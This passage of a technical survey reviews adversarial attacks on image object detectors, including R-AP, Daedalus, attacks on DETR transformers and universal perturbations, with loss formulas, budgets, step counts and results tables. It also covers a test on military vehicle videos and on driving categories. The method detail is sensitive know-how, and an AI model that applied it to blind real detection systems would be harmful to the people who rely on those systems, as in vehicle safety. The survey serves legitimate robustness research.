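Perturbations transferred better between detectors with the same architecture. Those computed on a ZFNet detector cut the accuracy of another ZFNet detector, trained on more data, from 61.1% to 22.2%, but lowered a VGG detector's accuracy only from 69.1% to 66.0%. Adding perturbations together improved transfer. The sum of four perturbations, computed on two detectors and two networks that label every pixel, lowered the accuracy of R-FCN, a detector not used to compute them, from 80.2% to 64.5%, though this was tested on only 110 images.

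### Attacking the region proposals

Li, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Adversarial Perturbation on Deep Proposal-based Models*, moved the attack one stage earlier. Many two-stage detectors share a few standard proposal networks, so a perturbation that ruins the proposals might damage all of them, whatever the second stage looks like. Their attack, R-AP, minimises the sum of two losses over the proposals that overlap a real object (IoU above 0.1) and have a confidence score s above 0.4:

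- The label loss is Σ log s, which falls as the confidence scores fall.
- The shape loss is the squared distance between the network's four corrections to each box (two for position, two for size) and a huge false value, 100,000.

Each step follows the combined gradient, rescaled to an L2 length of 30 on the 0–255 scale. The attack stops after 210 steps, when no such proposals remain, or when the peak signal-to-noise ratio of the image's brightness channel drops below 30 decibels. The last limit is effectively an L2 budget, because 30 decibels corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 8 grey levels at any image size.

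Li and colleagues report that every run used all 210 steps and stayed above 30 decibels, so the budget never limited the attack. The steps limit the perturbation's L2 norm to 210 × 30 = 6,300, or about 6.6 grey levels per value on a 640×480 colour image. Because no run stopped early, it also follows that the attack never removed all the proposals it was meant to suppress.

The false value of 100,000 may be part of the reason. The shape loss has a slope of about 200,000 with respect to each correction, while the slope of log s with respect to s is at most 2.5. After rescaling, only the direction of the combined gradient matters. The label loss probably had little effect on that direction, so R-AP as published looks mainly like an attack on box shapes.

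The attack was still effective on the detectors whose proposal networks Li and colleagues used. On 3,000 COCO images, with an IoU threshold of 0.5, the mAP of a VGG-based Faster R-CNN fell from 59.2% to 5.1%. Deeper networks lost less accuracy, and the mAP of one with 152 layers fell from 64.8% to 17.3%. Gaussian noise lowered mAP by less than one point.

There is much less evidence that detectors share a weakness. R-FCN, which was not used to compute the perturbations, fell from 60.1% to 52.0% under the best single perturbation and to 47.0% under a scaled sum of five. Detectors may use the same proposal network design, but with different weights.

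### Daedalus: Carlini and Wagner's search applied to NMS

DAG changes objects' labels, and R-AP distorts their bounding boxes. Daedalus, a fabrication attack by Wang and colleagues, makes the detector report thousands of boxes by giving them high scores and too little overlap for non-maximum suppression (NMS) to remove them.

Shrinking the boxes reduces their overlap. On a 416×416 image, neighbouring cells in YOLOv3's finest grid are 8 pixels apart. Two boxes of 100×100 pixels whose centres are 8 pixels apart share 9,200 pixels and together cover 10,800, an IoU of 0.85, so NMS with a threshold of 0.5 deletes one of them. If both shrink to 10×10 pixels around the same centres, they share 20 pixels and together cover 180, an IoU of 0.11, so NMS keeps both.

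**The objective.** Daedalus minimises ‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ), with a new loss f in place of the logit margin. Let sᵢ be the score of box i (objectness times the highest class probability), wᵢ and hᵢ its width and height, W and H those of the image, and dᵢⱼ the distance between the centres of boxes i and j. Wang and colleagues compared three losses, each averaged over the boxes of a class and then over the classes under attack:

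- f₁ = (sᵢ − 1)² + the mean IoU of box i with the other boxes
- f₂ = (sᵢ − 1)² + (wᵢhᵢ / WH)² + the mean of 1/dᵢⱼ²
- f₃ = (sᵢ − 1)² + (wᵢhᵢ / WH)²

f₁, f₂ and f₃ all push the scores towards 1. f₁ reduces the overlaps directly, f₂ shrinks the boxes and spreads them out, and f₃ only shrinks them. Comparing every pair takes a lot of computation, since 10,647 boxes can form about 57 million pairs.

Daedalus counts an attack as successful when the loss has fallen by a chosen fraction γ (gamma) from its value on the clean image. Wang and colleagues call γ the confidence of the attack. These are their results on ten COCO images with YOLOv3:

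| Loss | Time per image | Success at γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.7 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 2,376 s | 40% | 20% | 0% |
| f₂ | 1,549 s | 100% | 40% | 0% |
| f₃ | 1,337 s | 100% | 70% | 40% |

They chose f₃, which was the fastest and had the highest success rates. Its advantage in speed is clearer than its advantage in success rate. The success rates are weak evidence because γ measures each loss against its own starting value, so a 70% fall in f₁ is not equivalent to a 70% fall in f₃.

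f₃ also has a gap in its logic. Wang and colleagues argue that boxes stop overlapping once they are small enough, but this holds only if their centres differ. Two boxes with the same centre keep exactly the same IoU when both shrink by the same factor.

The size term is also very weak. A 100×100 box adds (10,000 / 173,056)² ≈ 0.003 to the loss, while a box on empty background, with a score near 0, adds almost 1. Nearly all of f₃ therefore comes from the scores, and γ is roughly the share of boxes that the attack gives high scores. Since YOLOv3 spreads its candidates over the whole image, many would survive NMS once their scores were high, even without shrinking.

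The attack keeps Carlini and Wagner's search almost unchanged but uses a different loss and a different criterion for success.

| Part | Carlini and Wagner | Daedalus |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel range | change of variables with tanh | the same |
| Constant c | binary search, 20 steps in their test of losses | binary search, at most 5 steps |
| Loss | margin between two logits | scores and areas of all boxes in the attacked classes |
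| Success | target label leads by κ | loss has fallen by the fraction γ |
| Rounding | rounds to grey levels and repairs the attack | no rounding step |

The L0 version changes only the pixels with the largest gradients in each round. It is poorly suited to a detector because every grid cell makes its own predictions, and a cell with no perturbation nearby may still produce normal boxes. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their L0 attack ends up changing most of the pixels, and it found no adversarial examples at γ = 0.9.

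YOLOv3 output 812 boxes on 100 clean COCO images and 286,469 on the perturbed versions. The average rose from about 8 boxes per image to about 2,900, which is 27% of all candidates. The false-positive rate, the share of output boxes that are wrong, was at least 90% even at γ = 0.1 and reached 99.9% at high γ. The mAP was between 45% and 59% on clean images, depending on the settings, and fell to zero on perturbed images once γ exceeded 0.2.

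The false-positive rate saturates quickly. If a detector reports 8 correct boxes and 2,900 false ones, removing 90% of the false ones still leaves a rate of 97%. Wang and colleagues tried a defence that discarded boxes smaller than about 4,200 square pixels. The rate barely moved, but that would have happened even if the filter had removed most of the false boxes. mAP didn't recover either, which is better evidence that the filter failed.

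Daedalus also defeated soft-NMS, which lowers the scores of overlapping boxes instead of deleting them, though Wang and colleagues crafted those adversarial examples from a single image. The extra boxes slow NMS down, and researchers designed later attacks mainly to cause this delay.

**Distortion.** Wang and colleagues published distortions that can't be plain L2 norms. The largest possible L2 norm for a 416×416 colour image on the 0–1 scale is √519,168 ≈ 721, and their average at γ = 0.9 is 14,391. The figures make sense as squared norms, the quantity in Carlini and Wagner's objective. On that reading, the L2 version made these changes:

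| γ | Published average | Root-mean-square change per value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 131 | 4.0 grey levels |
| 0.3 | 97 | 3.5 grey levels |
| 0.5 | 345 | 6.6 grey levels |
| 0.7 | 1,835 | 15 grey levels |
| 0.9 | 14,391 | 42 grey levels |

Wang and colleagues call the perturbations imperceptible, which is plausible up to about γ = 0.3 but not at 0.9, where the typical change is a sixth of the pixel range. Setting γ to 0.3 is already enough to reduce mAP to zero.

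The average perturbation is larger at γ = 0.1 than at γ = 0.3. This shouldn't happen with true minimums, because any perturbation that lowers the loss by 30% also lowers it by 10%, so the easier goal can never need a larger change to the same image. Either the two rows use different images, or the search, which tried only five values of c, ended far from the smallest perturbation. The L0 version's published figure at γ = 0.1 is also lower than the L2 version's, 88 against 131. These numbers are upper limits on the smallest perturbation and are probably well above it.

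Wang and colleagues expected perturbations to transfer poorly between detectors with different backbones, so they averaged the loss over YOLOv3, SSD and RetinaNet and computed one perturbation that worked on all three. They call such an example universal, but it is universal only across models, and each image still needs its own perturbation, which takes more than 20 minutes to compute for YOLOv3 alone.

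### Transformer detectors

Detectors in the DETR family gave attackers fewer components to target. DETR turns each of a small set of learned vectors, called queries, into one object or "no object", so it has neither NMS nor a dense map of objectness scores. But it does use attention, which determines how much each part of the image contributes to the transformer's description of every other part.

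Carlini and Wagner's attack carries over to DETR fairly directly because DETR outputs class logits for each query. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers* (Nazeri, Zhao and Pisu, 2024) keeps the squared L2 distance, the logit margin and the tanh substitution. It also presents a version for DETR that adds errors in box position and overlap from both the intermediate and last layers of the decoder (the part that produces the detections).

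This version starts with one small gradient step and then minimises the L2 distance from the resulting image, so that distance leaves out the change made by the first step. It sets the weights of its four loss terms by grid search, rather than searching for c separately on every image as Carlini and Wagner do. Perturbations transferred well between DETR models but poorly to Faster R-CNN.

Two attacks from 2025 use fixed budgets instead. Zhou, Li and colleagues, in *NumbOD*, wanted a method that doesn't depend on any internal component of the detector. NumbOD is white-box, but it uses only the final boxes and class scores, so it applies equally to detectors with and without NMS. For each object it selects the k predicted boxes with the highest IoU, and separately the k best that also have the correct label. It then combines three changes:

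- It pulls both corners of each selected box towards the point (0, 0), the corner of the image, so that the box moves away and collapses.
- It lowers the score of the correct class and raises that of the background.
- It splits the image into coarse shapes and fine detail with a wavelet transform, then penalises changes to the shapes and rewards changes to the detail.

The attack changes each pixel value by at most 8/255 (an L-infinity limit) and runs for 50 rounds of optimisation. Zhou and colleagues tested it on nine detectors, using 5,000 images from each of two datasets. On COCO, at an IoU threshold of 0.5, mAP fell from 51.0% to 0.4% for Faster R-CNN, from 53.3% to 0.6% for YOLOv5 and from 60.8% to 1.7% for Deformable DETR, a faster variant of DETR. VFNet, a one-stage detector, was the most resistant, with an mAP of 5.5% under attack. The DAG and R-AP attacks reduced the mAP of the same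 Faster R-CNN to 3.4% and 11.3% respectively.

*Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers*, by Yahn, Tekin and colleagues, presents AFOG, an attack that learns where in the image to concentrate the perturbation. AFOG multiplies a perturbation P by a map A, which holds a weight for each pixel, and adds the product to the image. P starts as random noise and A starts at 1 everywhere. In each of ten rounds, AFOG updates both arrays along the gradient of a loss that drives the boxes and classes away from the detector's predictions on the clean image, then projects the result back within a budget of 0.031. The paper describes this as projection onto a hypersphere, which would imply an L2 limit, but its results list 0.031 as an L-infinity norm, the same limit as NumbOD's 8/255.

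Yahn and colleagues tested the AFOG attack on twelve transformer detectors using COCO. Changing the attack's reference predictions gives two variants. The vanishing variant treats the clean image as containing no objects, and the fabrication variant treats every prediction, however unlikely, as a real object with a score of 1.

| Detector | Clean mAP | AFOG | Vanishing | Fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
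| DETR (ResNet-50) | 42.1 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 9.8 |
| Deformable DETR | 44.5 | 4.8 | 1.5 | 7.1 |
| AlignDETR | 51.4 | 18.1 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Swin-L | 56.8 | 7.3 | 2.4 | 8.6 |
| EVA (1 billion parameters) | 62.1 | 12.2 | 4.1 | 8.7 |
| DETA | 62.9 | 25.6 | 3.7 | 4.3 |

AlignDETR and DETA appear fairly robust under the general attack but collapse under both variants. A detector's apparent robustness can thus depend heavily on the attacker's goal, even with the same budget and number of steps.

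AFOG's learned map contributes less than its place in the design suggests. It cut the remaining mAP by a further 15.1% on average, which is only about one point for a detector left with 7%. A rough comparison on Deformable DETR also favours NumbOD over AFOG. NumbOD left the detector with 1.7% mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5, and an average that includes stricter thresholds, like the table's, could only be lower. But NumbOD ran for 50 rounds and AFOG for ten, and AFOG's vanishing variant did about as well as NumbOD.

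### Fixed budgets take over

Recent attacks on detectors mostly use fixed perturbation budgets. The L2 minimum-norm approach is now used mainly as a baseline, as in the work of Nazeri and colleagues. Speed is one likely reason, since AFOG takes about 1.5 seconds per image on DETR, whereas Daedalus took over 20 minutes on YOLOv3. A shared limit of 8/255 also makes attacks easy to rank and removes the need for a stopping rule.

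The AFOG paper's comparison on Faster R-CNN with Pascal VOC images shows this drawback. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares local patterns of brightness and contrast, and equals 1 for identical images. TOG is Chow and colleagues' fixed-budget attack.

| Attack | Remaining mAP (clean: 67.4) | Largest change | SSIM | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAG | 3.6 | 0.024 | 0.999 | 8.0 s |
| R-AP | 4.8 | 0.082 | 0.994 | 4.0 s |
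| TOG | 2.6 | 0.031 | 0.862 | 1.7 s |
| AFOG | 2.4 | 0.031 | 0.788 | 2.1 s |

Yahn and colleagues describe AFOG as superior in imperceptibility, but the results in this table contradict that claim. DAG, which is eight years older, leaves the image almost unchanged and reduces mAP by only 1.2 points less than AFOG. DAG changes the image so little because it stops when it succeeds, whereas a fixed-budget attack keeps perturbing the image after the detections have gone.

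The newest attack, *Corrupting Attention* (Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026), has the same limit. It ignores the detections during the attack and distorts the attention in DETR's encoder, which processes the image before any query uses it. One version pushes the attention of every location inside a detected object towards a uniform spread over the whole image. With a perturbation budget of 8/255 and ten steps, as in AFOG, DETR's mAP fell from 42.1% to 0.97%, while random noise within the same budget left it at 39.9%. The attack worked much better on the raw attention scores than on the values after softmax, which left mAP at 7.96%. Carlini and Wagner similarly preferred logits to probabilities.

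Jayasundara and colleagues also varied the budget, and even a limit of 2/255 brought DETR below the 4.1% that AFOG reached at 8/255.

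## One perturbation for many images, 2016–2026

The attacks on detectors described so far compute a new perturbation for every image. An attacker computes a universal perturbation δ once, on a set of training images, and reuses it on any other image. As with image-specific attacks, researchers developed universal perturbations against classifiers first.

### What sharing costs

Suppose a perturbation (δ₁, δ₂) changes a classifier's label for image A once δ₁ reaches 1, and for image B once δ₂ reaches 1. The shortest perturbation that changes A's label is (1, 0), and the shortest that changes B's is (0, 1), each with an L2 norm of 1. The shortest that changes both labels is (1, 1), with a norm of √2 ≈ 1.41. If m images each need a perturbation of norm 1 and all their directions are perpendicular, the shortest shared perturbation has norm √m, which is 100 for 10,000 images.

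The shortest perturbation shared by two images points halfway between their directions and has length 1/cos(θ/2), where θ is the angle between those directions.

| Angle between the two directions | Length of the shared perturbation |
|---|---|
| 0° | 1 |
| 60° | 1.15 |
| 90° | 1.41 |
| 120° | 2 |
| 170° | 11.5 |
| 180° | none exists |

In the last row, A needs δ₁ ≥ 1 and B needs δ₁ ≤ −1, so no perturbation can satisfy both. A shared perturbation is easier to find for real classifiers, because an image that cannot cross its nearest boundary may still cross into one of hundreds of other classes.

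Whether small universal perturbations exist depends on how closely the directions for different images align, and even slight alignment makes a large difference. If every pair of directions has the same cosine c, the shared length is √(m / (1 + (m − 1)c)), which never exceeds 1/√c. With c = 0.01, an angle of 89.4°, the length for the 10,000 images is about 10 instead of 100, and adding more images barely increases it.

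### The original algorithm

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, showed that they do exist for ImageNet classifiers. Their algorithm builds δ from many small corrections:

1. Start with δ = 0.
2. Take the next training image x. If δ already changes its label, move on to the next image.
3. Otherwise, use DeepFool to find the smallest extra change, in L2, that alters the label of x + δ. Add it to δ.
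4. Project δ back within the budget, which can limit its L2 or its L-infinity norm.
5. After each pass through the images, measure the fooling rate, meaning the share of training images whose label δ changes. Stop if it has reached a set target, and otherwise make another pass.

Each correction is a minimum-norm attack, but the whole procedure is a fixed-budget attack. It searches for any δ within the budget that fools enough images, not the smallest one.

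Projection can undo earlier progress. In the example with images A and B, an L2 budget of 1.2 allows the correction for A, which gives (1, 0). The correction for B then gives (1, 1), which exceeds the budget, so projection shrinks it to (0.85, 0.85). This fools neither image, although (1, 0) had fooled A. Further passes repeat the correction and shrinking without ever fooling either image. An L-infinity budget of 1 would have allowed (1, 1), so whether a shared perturbation fits can depend on the norm.

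Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed perturbations on 10,000 training images, about ten per class, and tested them on the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set. They limited the perturbations' L2 norm to 2,000 and their L-infinity norm to 10, on the 0–255 pixel scale.

| Network | Fooling rate, L2 ≤ 2,000 | Fooling rate, L-infinity ≤ 10 |
|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 85.6% | 93.3% |
| VGG-F | 87.0% | 93.7% |
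| VGG-16 | 90.3% | 78.3% |
| VGG-19 | 84.5% | 77.8% |
| GoogLeNet | 82.0% | 78.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 88.5% | 84.0% |

On a 224×224 colour image, a common input size for these networks, the L2 budget allows a root-mean-square change of about 5.2 grey levels. Using the full L-infinity budget on every value would give an L2 norm of about 3,880, so the two columns are not based on equal amounts of change. The fooling rate counts every changed label, including labels that were already wrong, so it is not the same as the loss of accuracy.

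The fooling rates on the training images were within 2.4 points of those on the validation images, so the perturbations had hardly overfitted. A perturbation computed on 500 images, fewer than one per class, fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of the validation set.

The perturbations also transferred between networks. With the L-infinity budget, fooling rates on networks other than the one used to compute δ ranged from 39% to 74%. The perturbation computed for VGG-16 transferred best overall, with fooling rates of at least 55% on each of the other five networks.

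### Evidence that the directions are correlated

As a baseline, a random perturbation with an L2 norm of 2,000 changed CaffeNet's label on only 10% of images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimated that random noise would need a norm of about 20,000 to change the label of most ImageNet images. In theory, that is roughly √d times the norm of the smallest perturbation that changes an image's label, where d is the number of pixel values. The smallest perturbation for a typical image therefore has a norm of about 52, and the universal perturbation's norm is about 39 times as large.

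The perturbation changed the labels of over 42,000 validation images, none of which were used to compute it. If the directions for different images were perpendicular, a perturbation of its length could fool about 39² ≈ 1,500 images by the √m rule, and it would have no effect on any others.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also tested the correlation directly. They computed the smallest perturbation for each of many validation images, scaled each one to length 1, and made them the columns of a matrix. The singular values of this matrix measure how the columns spread over a set of perpendicular directions. The values fell slowly for random vectors, as expected for unrelated columns, but quickly for CaffeNet's perturbations, so a few directions account for much of what fools the network on different images.

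To check that these directions matter, the researchers took the top 100 and drew a random vector of norm 2,000 from the space they span. It fooled nearly 38% of a separate set of images, almost four times as many as ordinary random noise. The algorithm does better because it searches for a good direction instead of drawing one at random. It can also find more than one, since shuffling the training images produced perturbations that were nearly perpendicular to each other, with cosines of at most 0.1.

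With a universal perturbation added, GoogLeNet misclassified most images under a few "dominant" labels, which the algorithm found without anyone specifying them. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that these labels occupy large regions of the space of images, which would help explain why the same perturbation direction can work on images of very different things.

The weakness is also hard to remove by training. Fine-tuning VGG-F on images with universal perturbations reduced the fooling rate of a newly computed perturbation from 93.7% to 76.2%, and repeating the fine-tuning brought no further improvement.

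Later methods mostly drop the image-by-image corrections. *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) describes one that treats δ like network weights and trains it with Adam on batches of images. According to *Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2023), the gradients tend to vanish in this kind of training when batches are small, and the search tends to settle in a poor local optimum when they are large.

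### Universal attacks on detectors

A detector makes the problem harder in one respect, because the fixed array δ has to work on objects at any position and size. But a convolutional network applies the same weights across the whole image, so a pattern that suppresses boxes in one corner has a good chance of doing so in another. The attacker can also give every image the same goal, an empty output, whereas a wrong label has to differ from what each image shows.

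*G-UAP* (Wu, Huang and Gao, 2019) applied this common goal to two-stage detectors, using a perturbation that makes the region proposal network mistake objects for background. DAG, the image-specific attack of 2017, needs a wrong label for each target, which an attacker cannot choose for images that do not exist yet. G-UAP needs no such labels and doesn't depend on how many objects an image contains. Wu, Huang and Gao report that it lowered the accuracy of three detectors on two datasets and that the perturbations transferred. The attack has no direct equivalent for one-stage detectors such as YOLOv3, which have no proposal network.

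**TOG.** The universal attack of Chow and colleagues covers that case. YOLOv3's training loss has terms for boxes that should contain an object (objectness, position and class) and one term for boxes that should be empty. TOG's vanishing attacks tell the loss that the image contains no objects at all, so only the last term remains. Apart from a constant weight, it is

L(δ) = −Σᵢ log(1 − Cᵢ(x + δ))

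where Cᵢ is the objectness of candidate box i and the sum runs over every candidate. A box with an objectness of 0.95 adds 3.0 to the loss, and a box at 0.05 adds only 0.05. The slope with respect to a box's logit is exactly Cᵢ, so the most confident boxes have the most influence on each step. Lower-ranked boxes that NMS would otherwise promote are already in the sum, which is why TOG doesn't have to select targets as DAG does.

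For the universal version, Chow and colleagues took one training image at a time, found the extra change that moved the detector towards an empty output, added it to δ and clipped every value to ±0.031. They used 12,800 training images, up to 50 passes and a step size of 0.0001, about a fortieth of a grey level, so no single image had much influence on the result.

Their image-specific vanishing attack has the same L-infinity budget, so the difference between the last two columns shows how much weaker the attack is when one perturbation is used for every image. The figures are mAP on the full test sets, which were not used to create the perturbation. VOC is Pascal VOC.

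| Detector and dataset | Clean mAP | Image-specific | Universal |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 (Darknet-53), VOC | 83.4 | 0.3 | 14.2 |
| YOLOv3 (MobileNet), VOC | 72.5 | 0.6 | 20.4 |
| SSD300, VOC | 78.1 | 5.6 | 31.8 |
| SSD512, VOC | 79.8 | 9.9 | 46.2 |
| YOLOv3 (Darknet-53), COCO | 54.9 | 0.5 | 12.7 |

The universal perturbation leaves YOLOv3 with 17% to 28% of its clean mAP and SSD512 with 58%. The image-specific attack is more damaging to YOLOv3, leaving it with almost none of its clean mAP.

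In return, the universal attack is fast to apply. For the MobileNet version of YOLOv3, training took 8 hours, after which each image took 0.00136 seconds, compared with 0.37 seconds for the image-specific attack. Including training, the universal attack takes less total time after about 78,000 images, or 43 minutes of video at 30 frames per second.

*Universal adversarial perturbations against object detection* (Li, Zhang and Huang, 2021) presents **Universal Dense Object Suppression (U-DOS)**, which stays closer to the original algorithm. For each training image, U-DOS computes an extra change δᵢ meant to stop the detector from reporting any objects, and uses it to update δ. The loss raises the probability of the background class and lowers those of the object classes.

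Teli and Oh (2021), in *Resilience of Autonomous Vehicle Object Category Detection to Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, used a modified version. They removed the background term because not all detectors have a background class, and minimised

Σᵣ P(r) + ‖δ + δᵢ‖

by gradient descent, starting from δᵢ = 0. P(r) is the highest class probability of detection r, and the norm here is the average absolute change per pixel. A separate limit applies to the L-infinity norm of δ.

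Teli and Oh define two measures for U-DOS. The "image-level blind degree" is the share of images in which the detector still finds at least one object above a confidence threshold, and the "instance-level blind degree" is the average number of objects it still finds per image. The names are misleading because a lower value on either measure means a blinder detector.

### Object category

Teli and Oh studied which objects are hardest to hide from a Faster R-CNN. They computed a separate perturbation for each of five COCO categories that matter for driving, with an L-infinity limit of 10, at most 500 images and a confidence threshold of 0.7. They kept only images in which the detector had found the category before the attack, so that objects it already missed would not count as successful attacks.

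They ranked the categories once by how well the detector held up as the perturbation grew, and once by how well it held up as the attack ran for more passes.

| Resilience | Larger norm (both measures) | More passes, by image | More passes, by object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most | person | person | person |
| | car | stop sign | car |
| | traffic light | car | traffic light |
| | truck | traffic light | stop sign |
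| Least | stop sign | truck | truck |

Only first place is stable in the published order (person, car, traffic light, truck, stop sign). The rest is much less certain, because stop signs are last in one ranking and second in another.

It is also unclear why people are hard to hide, and Teli and Oh leave the question to future work. One possible reason is that the detector is more robust on categories that appear more often in its training data. In COCO's training set, 64,115 images contain people, 12,251 cars, 6,127 trucks, 4,139 traffic lights and 1,734 stop signs. The ranking by norm follows the same order, except that trucks and traffic lights swap places.

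All the images came from the detector's training set, and Teli and Oh do not mention testing the perturbations on a held-out set. Their study compares categories but gives little indication of how well the perturbations would work on unseen images.

### Distance, vehicle type and camera

In 2024, van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf of the Dutch research organisation TNO tested unseen conditions much more thoroughly in *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*. They applied TOG's universal attack to videos of nine military and civilian vehicles, each driving in a circle 100 metres across. The cameras recorded visible light by day and mid-wave infrared by day and night, and the researchers trained a separate YOLOv3 detector for each of these three conditions. While computing δ, they randomly shifted, flipped, zoomed and distorted the frames, which should help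 the perturbation work on vehicles of different sizes in different places.

They chose an L-infinity budget of 8/255 after trying eight values on the daytime infrared videos. Without an attack, mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 was 0.59. It fell to 0.39 at 4/255, 0.16 at 6/255 and 0.03 at 8/255. At 4/255, the weakest setting, precision and recall were both slightly higher than with no perturbation even though mAP had dropped by a third, so small differences between neighbouring budgets mean little.

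**Distance.** The researchers computed a perturbation from vehicles at 1,500 metres and tested it at seven other distances.

| Distance | Clean mAP | With perturbation | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 0.86 | 0.09 | 90% |
| 2,000 m | 0.81 | 0.05 | 94% |
| 2,500 m | 0.69 | 0.15 | 78% |
| 3,000 m | 0.48 | 0.08 | 84% |
| 3,500 m | 0.50 | 0.08 | 84% |
| 4,000 m | 0.40 | 0.01 | 99% |
| 4,500 m | 0.10 | 0.00 | 100% |

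The abstract gives a median reduction of more than 95%, but the median of these figures is 90%. The perfect score at 4,500 metres is weak evidence, because the detector could barely find vehicles at that distance even without the perturbation. But a perturbation computed at a single distance clearly worked at distances up to twice as great, where the detector was still fairly reliable.

Two controls support the result. Random noise with the same L-infinity norm had almost no effect, and the same perturbation with its values shuffled lowered mAP by 16%. The shuffled version may have lowered mAP more than the noise did just because its L2 norm was larger. Training with fixed steps tends to push values to the limits of the allowed range, and an array of only ±8/255 values has an L2 norm 1.7 times that of uniform noise between those limits.

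**Vehicle type.** A perturbation computed from one infantry fighting vehicle and one SUV lowered the detector's average mAP on the other seven vehicles from 0.62 to 0.02 in daytime infrared, from 0.63 to 0.08 in night infrared, and from 0.70 to 0.19 in visible light. The result was less uniform in visible light, where the detector kept an mAP of 0.41 on one armoured personnel carrier, the BTR-70.

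**Camera and time of day.** The attack became much weaker when van Lier and colleagues applied a perturbation from one recording condition to another.

| Computed on | Tested on | Reduction in mAP |
|---|---|---|
| Infrared, day | Infrared, night | 39% |
| Infrared, day | Visible, day | 29% |
| Infrared, night | Infrared, day | 42% |
| Infrared, night | Visible, day | 18% |
| Visible, day | Infrared, day | 7% |
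| Visible, day | Infrared, night | 2% |

The researchers attribute the failure to the change of camera. But each condition had its own detector, so the network weights apparently changed along with the imagery, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects. Using a single detector trained on all three kinds of video would separate them.

All the videos came from one collection with a similar set-up throughout, so δ was not tested in settings such as a city street or a forest. The detector was also the same one used to compute δ. For an attacker with access to the detector and a camera pointed at one kind of scene, a few vehicles at one distance seem to be enough.

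### From classifiers to detectors

An attacker who cannot obtain the detector might compute a perturbation on a public classifier instead. In *Towards Cross-task Universal Perturbation against Black-box Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2020) trained a generator network to turn random noise into perturbations that make an ImageNet classifier give each image its least likely label. They scaled the output to an L-infinity limit of 20 grey levels, compared with 8 in the TNO study.

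The perturbations were smaller than the images in the detection datasets, so Zhang and colleagues either stretched them to fit or tiled them across the image. Their best perturbation, which came from the classifier DenseNet-169 and was tiled, lowered YOLOv3's mAP on COCO from 40.9% to 10.0% and Faster R-CNN's on Pascal VOC from 69.5% to 24.1%.

YOLOv3 thus kept 24% of its clean mAP, about the same as the 23% it kept under TOG's universal attack on COCO. This attack had no access to the detector, but its perturbation budget was two and a half times TOG's. Nguyen and colleagues warn against ranking attacks by their published results, because studies use different detectors, datasets, metrics and settings.

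Zhang and colleagues' own results give a further reason for doubt. The damage varied with the classifier and the number of ImageNet classes used in training when their generator was based on ResNet, but hardly varied when it was a recursive U-Net. With the U-Net, tiled perturbations lowered mAP by 17.9 points on YOLOv3 and 34.7 points on Faster R-CNN, whether the generator had trained on 10 classes or 1,000 and whether the classifier was DenseNet-169 or VGG-16.

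Zhang and colleagues suspect that the generator's recursive structure is the cause. A simpler explanation is that the generator learned little from the classifiers and produced nearly the same pattern regardless of its training. If so, a nearly arbitrary pattern with an amplitude of 20 grey levels is enough to halve the accuracy of Faster R-CNN. Zhang and colleagues report no test with random noise or a plain pattern of the same strength, which would have shown how much the training contributed.

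Other work makes this reading more plausible. *Data Free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black Box Attack* (2021) found that stripes and checkerboards, made without optimisation, are strong attacks on classifiers and also work on object detectors. Tiling also beat stretching in all 36 of Zhang and colleagues' comparisons using the ResNet generator. Repeated patterns suit a network that applies the same weights at every position in the image. The low-rank attacks on fixed cameras that appeared in 2025 also build perturbations from a few spatial patterns.

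The ResNet generator's best results beat the U-Net's by 11.6 points on YOLOv3 and 10.7 points on Faster R-CNN, so training on classifiers probably adds something. But much of the apparent transfer from classifiers to detectors may be a general sensitivity to strong repeated patterns.

### Search without gradients

Work on new ways to compute universal perturbations continues, but much of it still uses classifiers. *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* (Wang, Khosravy and colleagues, January 2026) presents an evolutionary search that needs only the network's outputs. It keeps a population of 50 candidate perturbations, scores each on a batch of 64 images, combines and randomly alters the best ones, and repeats this for 64 generations. The score is the misclassification rate minus a penalty for exceeding a norm limit that tightens over time. The search draws a new batch every four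 generations to discourage overfitting.

Wang, Khosravy and colleagues tested the method on three ImageNet classifiers and no detectors. They computed the perturbation on GoogLeNet alone.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | With perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 69.8% | 40.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 30.9% |
| ViT-B/16 (a transformer) | 81.1% | 58.2% |

During the evolutionary search, the perturbation's L2 norm fell from about 110 to 40. These figures appear to refer to pixel values normalised for the network. If so, 40 corresponds to roughly 2,300 on the 0–255 scale, slightly more than the L2 budget of 2016. With that budget, the original algorithm changed GoogLeNet's label on 82% of images. The evolutionary search is a considerably weaker attack, leaving GoogLeNet correct on 41% of images, but it needs no gradients.

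The search mainly made the perturbation smaller. In the run that Wang, Khosravy and colleagues illustrate, the misclassification rate rose only from 51.6% in the first generation, when the candidates were still close to random noise, to 54.7% in the last, or from 33 errors to 35 on a batch of 64 images. The perturbation also disrupted ResNet-50 more than the network it was computed on, as one might expect of noise that disturbs classifiers in general.

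## Spreading a perturbation over the frames of a video, 2017–2026

A camera on a moving car films a stop sign from a different distance and angle in every frame. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, argued that this makes adversarial stop signs mostly harmless. A pattern on the sign may fool a detector from one position, but the car passes through many positions as it approaches. If the detector finds the sign in most frames, a rolling majority vote over recent frames will also result in a detection.

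### The stop-sign dispute, 2017–2018

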